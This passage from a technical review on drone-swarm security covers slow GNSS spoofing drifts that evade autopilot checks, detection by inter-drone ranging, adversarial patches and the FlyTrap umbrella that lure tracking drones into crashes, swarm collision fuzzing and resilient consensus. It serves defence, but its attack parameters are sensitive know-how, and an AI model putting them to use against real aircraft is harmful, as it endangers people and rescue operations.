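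Take a simplified estimator with invented settings. Once a second it moves its position estimate a fraction $K=0.2$ of the way towards the satellite position, and it rejects any reading more than 3 metres from the prediction. It would throw out a sudden jump of 12 metres. Now let the false position move by only $v=0.2$ metres each second. If the motion sensors are otherwise perfect, the innovation $g$ changes from one second to the next according to

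$$g_{k+1} = (1-K)\,g_k + v$$

and settles at $v/K$, which is 1 metre. The alarm never sounds. After a minute the false position has moved 12 metres, and the estimate has followed to within 0.8 metres of it. The autopilot steers against the apparent drift, so the real drone ends up about 11 metres off course in the opposite direction while its telemetry shows it on the planned line. A geofence that uses the same estimate moves with the error.

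Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, found the same weakness when they ran the real ArduPilot software with simulated aircraft. They made the satellite-derived positions of eight drones drift at 20 centimetres per second until the error reached about 10.1 metres. In 20 runs, the autopilot's built-in checks raised no alarm on any drone.

Lowering the threshold would catch slower drifts but would also reject more genuine readings. Yao and colleagues point out that many single-drone defences ignore offsets of up to 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. A better method uses the history of the innovations. Random errors point in all directions and largely cancel over time, whereas a steady drift pushes the innovations the same way every second. Park and Yoo built a monitor that smooths the innovations and applied it to recorded simulation data.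 It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each drift speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, but in only one run in ten at half a centimetre per second.

The monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, against a target of 5 per cent. Even at the target rate, a swarm of ten drones would have at least one false alarm on about 40 per cent of flights, assuming the drones' false alarms are independent. A correct alarm alerts the operator that the position is wrong but does not give the drone a better one.

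A camera can supply a position by recognising a landmark with known coordinates. In Park and Yoo's simulation, a downward-facing camera tracked a drone's true position to about 6 centimetres while it could see all the coloured markers on the ground. Beyond about 4 metres, it could no longer see them all, and the error rose sharply. Floods make landmarks harder to recognise, since water may hide the roads and field boundaries on the stored map. Combining satellite, inertial and visual estimates is still worthwhile because one false signal rarely corrupts all three, but the estimator must be able to reject the satellite position when the other two disagree with it, because averaging all three would still let a false position skew the result.

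### Comparing positions with measured distances

A swarm has evidence that a single drone lacks, because its members can measure how far apart they are. They can do this by timing short radio pulses between one another, without using satellites. Let $\hat{\mathbf p}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf p}_j$ be the positions that two drones report, and $d_{ij}$ the distance they measure. The distance error is

$$r_{ij} = \bigl|\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf p}_i - \hat{\mathbf p}_j \rVert - d_{ij}\,\bigr|$$

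Suppose drones A, B and C hover at (0,0), (100,0) and (0,100), in metres, and report those positions correctly. Drone D is at (100,100), but spoofing makes it report (112,100). The table shows the distances calculated from the reported positions, with the errors in brackets, for this case and two others.

| Pair | Measured distance | D reports a 12 m shift | D reports a 5 m shift | All four report a 12 m shift |
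|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 141.4 m | 150.1 m (8.7) | 145.0 m (3.6) | 141.4 m (0) |
| B and D | 100.0 m | 100.7 m (0.7) | 100.1 m (0.1) | 100.0 m (0) |
| C and D | 100.0 m | 112.0 m (12.0) | 105.0 m (5.0) | 100.0 m (0) |

How much of D's false shift a neighbour detects depends on its direction from D. The shift points directly away from C, so C detects all of it. B detects almost nothing because the line from B to D is at right angles to the shift. If every drone checked only its nearest neighbour, the swarm could miss an error that a third drone would easily detect.

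The comparison also suggests that D is the drone in error, since A, B and C agree with one another and every large error involves D. With only two drones, the comparison could not show which one was wrong. A, B and C can also work out where D is. Two points, (0,0) and (100,100), lie 100 metres from both B and C, and only the second is 141.4 metres from A.

A lower threshold lets the swarm detect smaller shifts. A threshold of 3 metres would catch the 5-metre shift through A and C, while a threshold of 10 metres would miss it and catch the 12-metre shift only through C. The threshold can't be very low, because ordinary satellite errors would exceed it. But if neighbours use D's position to steer, even a modest error in it may cause a collision between drones that nobody spoofed.

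### From four drones to a large swarm

In a larger swarm, several drones may report false positions at once, and each drone can measure distances only to those nearby. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether any arrangement of the drones fits all the reported positions and measured distances, within set tolerances. The exact test is hard to compute, so the paper relaxes it into a semidefinite program, a form of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. If the relaxed version has no solution, the reports must conflict. However, a solution does not prove that they are all true, because the relaxed version accepts more arrangements than the original.

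To find the drones that report false positions, the method starts with a list of drones whose distances look wrong and tests whether each one, together with its neighbours, fits the trusted group. An accurate drone can fail this test because it is flying beside a false one. A second version retests each member of a failed group individually, which also lets it handle several drones that falsify their positions together to make an accurate one look false. This version finds more of the false reporters but also wrongly flags more accurate drones.

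Bi and colleagues tested both versions in MATLAB. Their examples used 30 drones placed at random in a cube, and they averaged results over 100 random swarms. Compared with two weak methods, one of which picks suspects at random, detection improved by up to 65 per cent against attackers acting separately, 55 per cent against colluding attackers and 51 per cent against a mixture. Because these figures are only comparisons, they do not show how many attackers a real swarm would miss.

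The tolerance is also very coarse. If the cube were a kilometre wide, the simulated measurement noise would be about 1 metre and the ranging limit 300 metres. The published condition would then allow an error of up to 22,500 square metres in a squared distance. D's 12-metre shift would pass, because it changes the squared distance to C from 10,000 to 12,544 square metres, an error of only 2,544. Bi and colleagues say that users can adapt the limit to their measuring equipment, which would be necessary to protect drones 100 metres apart.

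In May 2026, Wang and colleagues built a cooperative defence on this method. Each drone compares measured distances with reported positions and converts the errors into a probability that someone is spoofing a given drone. When a drone is suspect, a semidefinite program estimates its actual position, using neighbours with trustworthy positions as reference points. The scheme then weights and combines this estimate and the satellite position.

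Consulting more neighbours uses more energy and radio time, so a second part of the scheme determines how widely each drone should cooperate. It models the attacker and the swarm as opponents in a game. The attacker tries to cause a large position error without being detected, and the swarm adjusts its effort as the distance errors change. Each drone sets its cooperation range to keep down the expected total of delay, computing energy and risk from a wrong position.

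Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones with a basic communication radius of 10 metres and a maximum sensing radius of 50 metres. One drone in five was an insider that might misreport its position. Between seconds 2 and 5, a false ground station spoofed a drone at the edge of the swarm, making it drift at about 12 metres per second. During the attack, the scheme had a lower defence cost than three alternatives, including one in which all drones always cooperated.

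That result supports a claim about efficiency. Wang and colleagues plot defence cost but don't report a detection rate or the remaining position error, so the test does not establish how well the scheme locates a spoofed drone. The attack was also easy to notice. Its drift was 60 times as fast as the 20 centimetres per second that ArduPilot's checks failed to detect, and it affected a single drone whose neighbours still had good positions.

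### When the whole swarm shifts together

As the last column of the four-drone table shows, no threshold can reveal an attack that shifts all the reported positions by the same amount in the same direction, because the distances between them stay the same. Park and Yoo reproduced the method of Bi and colleagues and tested it against a slow drift common to all the reported positions. It flagged one of 60 attack runs (1.7 per cent), which is below the 5 per cent false-alarm rate they had allowed.

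Producing such a shift is harder than spoofing one drone. When a single transmitter spoofs a whole swarm, all the drones compute nearly the same position, so the distance check detects the attack immediately. A research system called GNSS-WASP avoids this by using several synchronised transmitters. In its developers' experiments, the spoofed positions of two receivers about 10 metres apart preserved the distance between them with an average error of 0.97 metres.

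One remedy is a position reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises a landmark. A single trusted reference is enough to detect a shift common to the whole swarm. For example, drone A's camera might place it at (0,0) while its receiver reports (12,0). Recovering every drone's position from distances alone requires at least three drones with references, not all in a straight line. Otherwise, the computed formation could be a mirror image of the real one. In Park and Yoo's simulation of eight drones, four of which had references, this method reduced the position error of the other four from 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres. In tests, it still worked when a quarter of the references were false but failed when half were.

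References can drift too, for example when a camera slowly loses its alignment with the map. Let $\gamma$ be the reference's drift speed, $T$ the length of the flight and $t_s$ the time at which the attack starts. In the worst case, where both drifts point the same way, Park and Yoo's basic detector can notice an attack only above the speed

$$v^* = \frac{2\gamma}{1-t_s/T} + v_{\text{noise}}$$

where $v_{\text{noise}}$ allows for random measurement error and came to about 1.3 centimetres per second in their simulation. With a reference drifting at 1 centimetre per second and an attack that starts 20 seconds into an 80-second flight, the limit is about 4 centimetres per second. An attacker just below it could move the swarm 2.4 metres unnoticed, so the drones need at least that much extra clearance from buildings.

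The other remedy relies on a false transmitter being much closer than a satellite. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, compare the raw signal timings at different drones instead of the positions calculated from them. If a transmitter is at distance $d$, its signal travels an extra $q^2/(2d)$ to reach a drone at distance $q$ from the centre of the formation, measured across the line of sight. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, that is 20 centimetres. For a real satellite it is less than a millimetre. The attacker can't remove these differences by delaying a whole signal, because the delay affects every drone equally.

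In simulation, 16 drones flying straight detected GNSS-WASP in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods. When the formation turned and the receivers measured the signals' frequency shifts precisely, the drones detected it in every period. The countermeasure proposed by GNSS-WASP's developers detected it in at most 5 per cent of periods on the same data. A transmitter can avoid detection by being far enough away, but the distance it needs grows with the square of the swarm's width, so spreading the drones out makes this harder. The simulated receivers had simpler noise than real ones, and no one has tested the detection method in flight.

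### Learned spoofing detectors

The checks described so far use fixed formulas. A learned detector instead trains on examples of normal and false signals, and may pick up combinations of clues that an engineer would not write into a formula. The reliability of its results depends on how the false examples were made. Editing the coordinates in a recording changes the position but not the signal strength or timing, whereas a real spoofing transmitter disturbs those too, especially as it takes over from the genuine signal.

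Several detectors have been trained only on artificial attacks. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) used a program that generates them. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) altered the GPS values in recorded car journeys and set its alarm thresholds at the largest disagreement it had observed between GPS and the car's own sensors. These thresholds are the same kind of fixed limit as before, so a drift that stays within them would not set off an alarm. The flights by Tariq and co-workers also used artificial attacks, with signals injected by software. Homaei and colleagues report that the detector, OrbitGuardNet, did well both in those flights and in simulation.

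*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses recordings of a road vehicle during GPS spoofing with real radio equipment. In the largest set, the normal and spoofed data come from separate recording sessions, so a model could score well by recognising the session rather than the spoofing. The study therefore holds out recordings from another location for testing, and measures the delay before an alarm on a continuous drive with two attacks.

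*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) trains its detector on signal-quality measurements from a software-defined-radio spoofing dataset. A single receiver recorded them all, and the study divides them among ten simulated drones. The data therefore cannot show how one false signal would look to ten real drones at different places in a formation, which is information that only a swarm could use. Collecting it would take several drones and a lawful spoofing transmission, such as those at Jammertest.

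## Protecting what the cameras recognise

Without a transmitter or a key, anyone who can place an object where a drone will see it can influence the drone's camera images. In the flood search, a printed pattern might make the person detector miss someone in plain sight, or report someone on an empty roof.

### How a small change misleads a trained model

Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change to the image that raises the loss. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's problem as

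$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal L\bigl(f(\mathbf x+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model, $\mathcal L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker is able to make. If $\mathbf x+\delta$ produces a wrong answer, it is an adversarial example.

An attacker can fool a detector by changing each pixel only slightly, because the effects add up over many pixels. Take a simplified detector that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is high enough. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the total by only about 0.01, because most of it cancels out. Real networks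 are more complicated, but this is why a detector's good performance on noisy pictures is little evidence that it will perform well under attack.

An attacker who wants to alter every pixel must reach the image after the camera has recorded it, for example by controlling drone 4. An adversarial patch needs no such access. It confines the change to one area, such as a printed sheet, but can alter that area as strongly as the printer allows. The pattern then has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. (Readable words in a scene can also mislead a language model, but that calls for other defences.)

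### Why the view from above is different

Developers usually start from detectors trained on ground-level pictures. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one well-known detector performed 50 per cent worse on drone images than on two ground-level collections, and that another performed 30 per cent worse on aerial images of tiny people.

*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) collected published tests of the same methods under easier and harder viewing conditions. Accuracy was lower under the harder conditions in 315 of 318 comparisons. On one set of drone videos, detectors kept 27 per cent of their low-altitude accuracy at high altitude, and 37 per cent of their side-view accuracy from a bird's-eye view. Of 14 trackers, 13 did worse with fewer frames per second. In one collection of images taken over water, however, the highest flights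 gave the best results, though their camera angles and mix of objects also differed.

Much of the difficulty comes from how small objects appear in the images. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses simulated images in which each pixel covers about 5.6 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a person lying on a roof is about 30 pixels long, and the shoulders of someone standing directly below the camera are about nine pixels wide.

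The same loss of detail weakens a patch. If a patch has $R$ printed cells along a side of length $s$, and each pixel covers a length $g$ on the ground, the number of cells that fall across one pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

For a 2-metre patch with 256 cells per side, $\rho$ is about 7, so the camera averages away the fine texture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera placed such patterns on simulated vehicle roofs and tested a model that labels each pixel. Viewed from almost directly above, the patterns succeeded 69 per cent of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The patterns had little effect on the study's four object detectors, raising their failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control decal of the same size.

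Tests with printed patches have given conflicting results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera detected no effect from theirs, but the test was too small to rule out the 12 per cent success rate that the simulation predicted. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a patch about 1.2 metres wide on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect in images from a real drone. In outdoor tests, Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that a roof patch designed with full knowledge of the detector reduced its score for a car to between 20 and 34 per cent of the normal value, although patches laid around the car had worked best in digital tests. A patch's digital success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when printed. Flying higher is not a reliable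 defence against patches, because it also makes people harder to detect.

### FlyTrap

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patterned umbrella could draw in a drone that follows a person by camera. The drone's tracker draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The umbrella made the tracker shrink the box onto part of the pattern, so the drone moved closer.

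The team used four published trackers (MixFormer and three versions of SiamRPN), then three commercial drones whose software it could not inspect.

| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Four published trackers | 53.6 per cent average success |
| Recorded video, unfamiliar person and place | Four published trackers | 34.0 per cent average success |
| Drone carried by hand, starting 6 to 12 m away | MixFormer and one SiamRPN, with the strongest patterns | Within 0.5 m in every trial |
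| Flight, starting 12 m away | DJI Mini 4 Pro | Within 9 m in 6 of 10 flights, within 6 m in 3, no crashes |
| Flight, starting about 2 m away | DJI Neo | Crash in 6 of 10 flights |
| Flight, starting about 2 m away | HoverAir X1 | Crash in 8 of 10 flights |

The video score averages over many thresholds for how much the box shrank and how confident the tracker was. It is demanding, since a tracker that always halved the box would score only about 50 per cent. A printed photograph of the person being followed scored 36.0 per cent.

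In the tests behind the perfect score in the third row, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size, instead of letting it fly autonomously, for safety. The flights are better evidence, but there were only ten per drone, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, which suggests that the printed pattern caused the effect, rather than the umbrella covering the person's body.

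In simulation, the effect was much weaker when the umbrella pointed 30 degrees away from the camera. The patterns worked at up to 20 metres, and some worked at 30 or 40. None of the tests involved a swarm. According to Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, the team disclosed the weakness to DJI and HoverAir. The team presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

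### When a wrong distance steers the aircraft

A single camera can estimate distance from apparent size. If a person of height $s$ fills a box $p$ pixels high, and the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, the distance is

$$d=\frac{fs}{p}$$

Suppose the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction $r$ of its proper height. The computed distance becomes $d/r$. A drone told to stay at $d_0$ therefore moves until $d/r=d_0$, which puts it at

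$$d=r\,d_0$$

With $r=0.5$, a drone that should stay 12 metres away computes that distance as 24 metres and moves in to 6 metres. If the software only labelled a recording, the same error would just make the displayed distance wrong.

In flight, the error also changes the next image. As the drone approaches, the camera sees the pattern in more detail, and Xie and colleagues found that this made their strongest patterns shrink the box further. If $r$ drops to 0.25 at 6 metres, the drone keeps approaching until it is 3 metres away. A test on recorded video cannot show this feedback, so a tracker that steers a drone also needs closed-loop tests.

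Schilling and colleagues' drones use apparent size to measure the distance to their neighbours. FlyTrap did not test that use, but the same relation between size and distance applies. If two drones normally stay 2.3 metres apart and each draws the box around the other 40 per cent too short, they will settle about 1.4 metres apart.

### Training against misleading images

Adversarial training adds misleading images to the training data, together with the correct answers. In its standard form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst change in $\Delta$:

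$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(\mathbf x+\delta),y\bigr)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over the training images. Each training step has to solve the attacker's problem as well as the defender's, which takes more computing time. The result also depends on $\Delta$, because training against small changes to every pixel may not help against a large patch.

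Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Wang, Lau and colleagues cite losses of up to 20 per cent from direct adversarial training, and a 36 per cent loss for one object-detection method. When they tried direct adversarial training with the few hundred labelled images that a drone operator might have, training was highly unstable and the results were poor.

Their own method, ARMOR, puts random patches on the objects in the training images and blacks out the background in some of them. It needs no extra labels. The next table gives each detector's average confidence score for the cars in the test images, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting an object. "Fine-tuned" means the detector had ordinary extra training on local images.

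| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Fixed camera, patch designed to beat the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Fixed camera, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Moving drone, patch designed to beat the defence | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
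| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR helps against every attack tested, and in most tests it does little harm when there is no patch. With motion blur, however, its confidence on unpatched cars falls to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned model. This is a serious drawback for a search drone, which is usually moving. A different version of the attack also lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just under the reporting threshold. All these tests used cars, so an operator looking for people would have to repeat them with images of people.

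Other defences search the image for a patch and cover it before the detector runs. In an example from the same study, such a program found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch the program had covered.

### Guarantees against patches

*IPG* (2025) explains that a certified defence mathematically guarantees protection against a specified attack. For example, it might guarantee that no single patch below a certain size can hide an object. Attackers cannot get around such a guarantee by learning how the defence works, which is how they defeated many defences that had only passed tests.

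The guarantee holds only when the attack fits its assumptions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that certified methods require strict assumptions about the attacker and fix the size and number of patches in advance. The looters could fall outside those assumptions by using a larger sheet, two sheets, or a realistic dummy, which is not a patch.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Randomised smoothing, a related method, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Wang, Lau and colleagues say it needs thousands of runs per image. Schilling and colleagues analysed five images a second, so even 1,000 runs per image would mean 5,000 runs a second on a drone's small computer. The method's guarantee covers limited changes across the whole image, not patches, and the method performed poorly even against random patches. Xie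 and colleagues knew of no certified defence for trackers of the kind FlyTrap attacked.

### Agreement between frames

A less demanding defence compares successive images. A person does not vanish for a fifth of a second or jump 10 metres sideways, so software can reject detections that imply either. This works well against brief errors, but FlyTrap's patterns produce steady ones, and Xie and colleagues adapted the patterns to evade three published consistency checks.

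PercepGuard checks whether the box around a detected object moves and changes shape like a pedestrian. It flagged 60.7 per cent of the original attacks but only 2.8 per cent of the adapted ones. Its false-alarm rate in normal tracking was 0.7 per cent.

VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate detector and with an estimate of the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent after the adaptation. It also raised false alarms for 66.3 per cent of images with an ordinary umbrella, which people waiting for rescue in heavy rain may well be holding. The team had to adapt VOGUES from tracking many objects to tracking one and retrain part of it, so the original might perform differently.

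VisionGuard checks for unexpected changes in the drone's motion. In a flight simulator, it missed the umbrella attack at every threshold tested, even those sensitive enough for normal tracking to trigger false alarms. The simulation used only one attack sequence, but the reason for the failure is general. A drone that drifts smoothly towards an umbrella moves much as it would if the person it was tracking were walking away.

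Frame checks need little extra equipment, but they delay each decision until several images have arrived. At five images a second, a check that needs ten images takes two seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres.

### Agreement with depth and other sensors

A depth sensor measures distance without first recognising a person. If the tracker puts the person at 24 metres and the depth sensor finds the nearest surface in that direction at 12 metres, the drone should stop approaching. According to DroneXL (2026), the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors to check its camera against. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed in the FlyTrap flights, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it verifies the tracker's state in a way the two lighter drones do not. They did not test a depth check, so it is unknown how often one would stop the attack.

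An approximate check needs no new sensor. If the drone is at height $h$ above the person and the camera looks down at an angle $\alpha$ below the horizontal, the distance is

$$d=\frac{h}{\sin\alpha}$$

At a height of 6 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, the formula gives a distance of 12 metres, whatever is printed on the umbrella. It assumes that the drone knows the person's height above the ground. If the person is on a roof 3 metres up, the real distance along the same line is only 6 metres, so the check needs a generous safety margin over a flooded town.

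Extra sensors add weight, use power and need regular calibration. They can also introduce weaknesses. Xie and colleagues, for example, cite an earlier attack on the two-camera depth estimation that some drones use to avoid obstacles. Measuring an object's distance also doesn't identify it, so depth alone can't distinguish a dummy on a roof from a person in the same place.

### Agreement between drones

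A swarm can photograph the same cell several times and take a vote. Suppose three drones each give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two drones err or all three do:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

Voting cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent if the three drones' errors are independent. But drones that run the same model may make the same mistakes. If a shared weakness makes all three wrong in 8 per cent of cells, and independent errors bring each drone's total to 10 per cent, the majority is wrong in about 8.1 per cent of cells and voting loses most of its benefit. In a cell where the looters have placed a pattern that fools the shared model from every drone's position, all three votes are wrong.

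Retraining copies of one model separately may not stop the same attack from working on all of them. In the fixed-camera tests of Wang, Lau and colleagues, a patch designed for the original detector also lowered the fine-tuned version's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. Models of different types share fewer weaknesses. When Xie and colleagues tried patterns made for one tracker on the others, the average success rate was 13.1 per cent for one design and 4.0 per cent for the other. But the umbrella that worked best across trackers also worked on commercial drones from two manufacturers. Using different models therefore lowers the risk without removing it, and the operator has to train, test and update each one.

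Different viewpoints should also help. The roof patterns of Shrestha, Mahima and Perera stopped working when the camera saw them from well to the side instead of from above, and the umbrella has to face its target. Both results come from tests with one camera at a time, so they support the idea only indirectly. The drones must also recognise that their images show the same person. Angelidis and colleagues tested how well general-purpose vision-language models match objects between views, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is human performance. The median model scored 0.50 on one benchmark and 0.13 on a pooled set of newer ones.

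A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for a search. Suppose each drone misses 10 per cent of the people in view and falsely reports someone in 5 per cent of empty cells, again independently. Requiring reports from two of three drones misses 2.8 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 0.7 per cent of empty cells. Acting on any single report misses only 0.1 per cent of people but raises a false alarm in 14 per cent of empty cells. To avoid sending a boat to every false alarm, the swarm can look again after a lone report, from a different angle and, if possible, with a different model. The extra flight uses battery power that the drone could have used to search another cell.

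## Coordinating safely when one drone is wrong or lying

Drones keep formation by steering by the positions their neighbours report, so a drone that reports a false position can cause other drones to crash. A compromised drone can do this on purpose, and can also send false values whenever the swarm has to agree on something, such as a common search height.

### How one drone's error becomes another drone's crash

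In the cohesion term of Schilling and colleagues, with weight $w$ and $n$ neighbours, an error $\mathbf e$ in one neighbour's reported position changes the pull by

$$\Delta\mathbf c=\frac{w\,\mathbf e}{n}$$

In an invented example, drone 5 has four neighbours, $w$ is 0.5 per second, and a church tower stands ahead. The separation term pushes the drone right at 2 metres per second. The group's average position is 2 metres to the drone's left, so the cohesion term pulls it left at 1 metre per second. Drone 5 therefore moves right at 1 metre per second and clears the tower.

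Now suppose drone 4's receiver places it 10 metres too far to the left. The average moves 2.5 metres, the pull to the left grows to 2.25 metres per second, and drone 5 drifts back towards the tower at 0.25 metres per second. In most designs the separation term grows as the drone nears the tower, so whether drone 5 hits it depends on how steeply that term rises and how fast the drone can change course.

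Yao and colleagues call this weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability. The cause of a crash is hard to trace, because an investigator who starts with the wreck of drone 5 finds nothing wrong with its navigation, and drone 4 may have flown home undamaged. The error can also be small enough to pass drone 4's own checks.

### SwarmFuzz as a design test

Fuzzing means running software on many different inputs to find one that makes it fail. Yao and colleagues' SwarmFuzz applies this method to the rule that steers a swarm. It gives one simulated drone a false position and looks only for cases in which another drone collides or stops making progress.

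The June 2026 version of the study tests two published algorithms in SwarmLab, a simulator that models the motion of small quadcopters. The first, which the study calls the Vicsek algorithm, dates from 2018 and has flown on 30 real drones. It gives formation priority over avoiding collisions. The second, the Olfati-Saber algorithm of 2002, treats neighbours and obstacles as sources of attraction and repulsion, and gives priority to avoiding collisions.

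The Vicsek swarms flew to a destination 233.5 metres away, past a single obstacle. The Olfati-Saber swarms explored a 300-metre square with 14 obstacles. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false shift. None of the missions had a collision when all positions were true. The table gives the percentage of missions in which a tool found at least one failure.

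| Swarm size and false shift | Vicsek, graph-based tool | Vicsek, later tool | Olfati-Saber, later tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones, 5 m | 21 | 28 | 61 |
| 5 drones, 10 m | 49 | 49 | 75 |
| 10 drones, 5 m | 36 | 42 | 87 |
| 10 drones, 10 m | 59 | 65 | 99 |
| 15 drones, 5 m | 54 | 83 | 97 |
| 15 drones, 10 m | 74 | 94 | 100 |
| Average | 48.8 | 60.2 | 86.5 |

These figures are the share of missions in which a crash was possible and the tool found it, assuming an attacker who knows the route, the obstacle and the control rule. They are not the chance that a spoofed swarm will crash. The 60.2 and 86.5 per cent figures also cannot be used to rank the two rules, because one swarm had to pass a single obstacle and the other had 14.

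Some of these tests miss failures that others find. The graph-based tool estimates how strongly each drone influences the others and tries the most influential pairs first. It found no failures under the Olfati-Saber rule. The later tool compares two simulated flights, one with true positions and one with the false position throughout. If a neighbour passes the obstacle on the left in one flight and on the right in the other, an error of some intermediate length should take it into the obstacle, and the tool finds that length by repeated halving. It found failures in 86.5 per cent of the missions that the graph-based tool had cleared. With five drones and a 10-metre shift under the Vicsek rule, random testing found failures in only 8 per cent of missions, against 49 per cent for the graph-based tool, so a swarm that survives a few hundred random trials may still have the weakness.

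### What designers can change

The most direct remedy is to keep drones farther from obstacles. Missions in which a drone passed close to an obstacle in undisturbed flight were generally the most vulnerable. A designer can measure that distance for every drone in an ordinary simulation, then move the route or widen the formation where the distance is small.

Crowding probably also explains why larger swarms failed more often. All the simulated swarms started within the same 50-metre range, so 15 drones flew closer together than five. Larger swarms failed more often even though, by the formula above, one false position should affect a drone less when it has more neighbours. A test that held the spacing constant would show whether the number of drones matters in itself.

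Yao and colleagues also advise designers to allow for sensor errors when they tune the weights. Raising the weight on avoidance isn't enough, because the Olfati-Saber rule already puts avoidance first and its drones ran into each other instead. In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle. It stopped, hemmed in by its neighbours, and another drone flew into it. In a second case, two drones steered around obstacles onto crossing paths. Based on the formula, limiting the cohesion term near obstacles could help, but the study did not test this, and a designer who adds such a limit should run the test again.

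Detection has to be quick. The failures that the later tool found required a false position lasting about 8 seconds on average under the Vicsek rule and little more than one second under the Olfati-Saber rule. A monitor that watches for ten seconds before raising an alarm can catch a slow drift but would be too late to prevent these failures.

Yao and colleagues simplified their simulation by changing the position readings in software, keeping the error constant and leaving out wind. They also assumed that the false signal reached only one drone, which is harder to arrange in a dense swarm than in a spread-out one. Perhaps most important, both rules relied on satellite positions alone to avoid collisions. A drone with its own obstacle sensor might stop in time, or it might avoid the tower but end up in one of the pile-ups just described.

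### Agreeing despite false values

A compromised drone can report any value its attacker chooses. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of misbehaviour. A malicious drone ignores the agreed procedure but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine drone may also send different values to different neighbours, such as a search height of 30 metres to one and 80 metres to another. Byzantine behaviour is difficult over open radio broadcasts, because all the neighbours hear the same message, but easy over separate links to each neighbour.

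Resilient consensus lets honest members agree on a value even when other members send false ones. LeBlanc and colleagues require that the honest members' values approach a single value and always stay within the range of those members' starting values.

Plain averaging does not protect a swarm from a drone that is wrong or lying. If every drone repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values, but one drone never changes its value, all the others eventually converge to that drone's value.

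The Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm discards extreme values before it averages. The designer first chooses $F$, the number of compromised drones to tolerate. In each round, every honest drone does the following.

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values larger than its own, it discards the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It treats the values smaller than its own in the same way, starting with the smallest.
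3. It averages what remains with its own value, which it never discards, and takes the result into the next round.

The average may be weighted, provided that each value kept has at least some fixed minimum weight.

Suppose five drones that all hear one another are settling on a search height, and $F=1$. One drone has the value 50 metres. Its neighbours send 48, 51, 52 and a false 90. Plain averaging gives

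$$\frac{50+48+51+52+90}{5}=58.2$$

Under W-MSR, the drone discards 90, the largest of the three values above 50, and 48, the only value below 50. It then averages the remaining values, 50, 51 and 52, to get 51.

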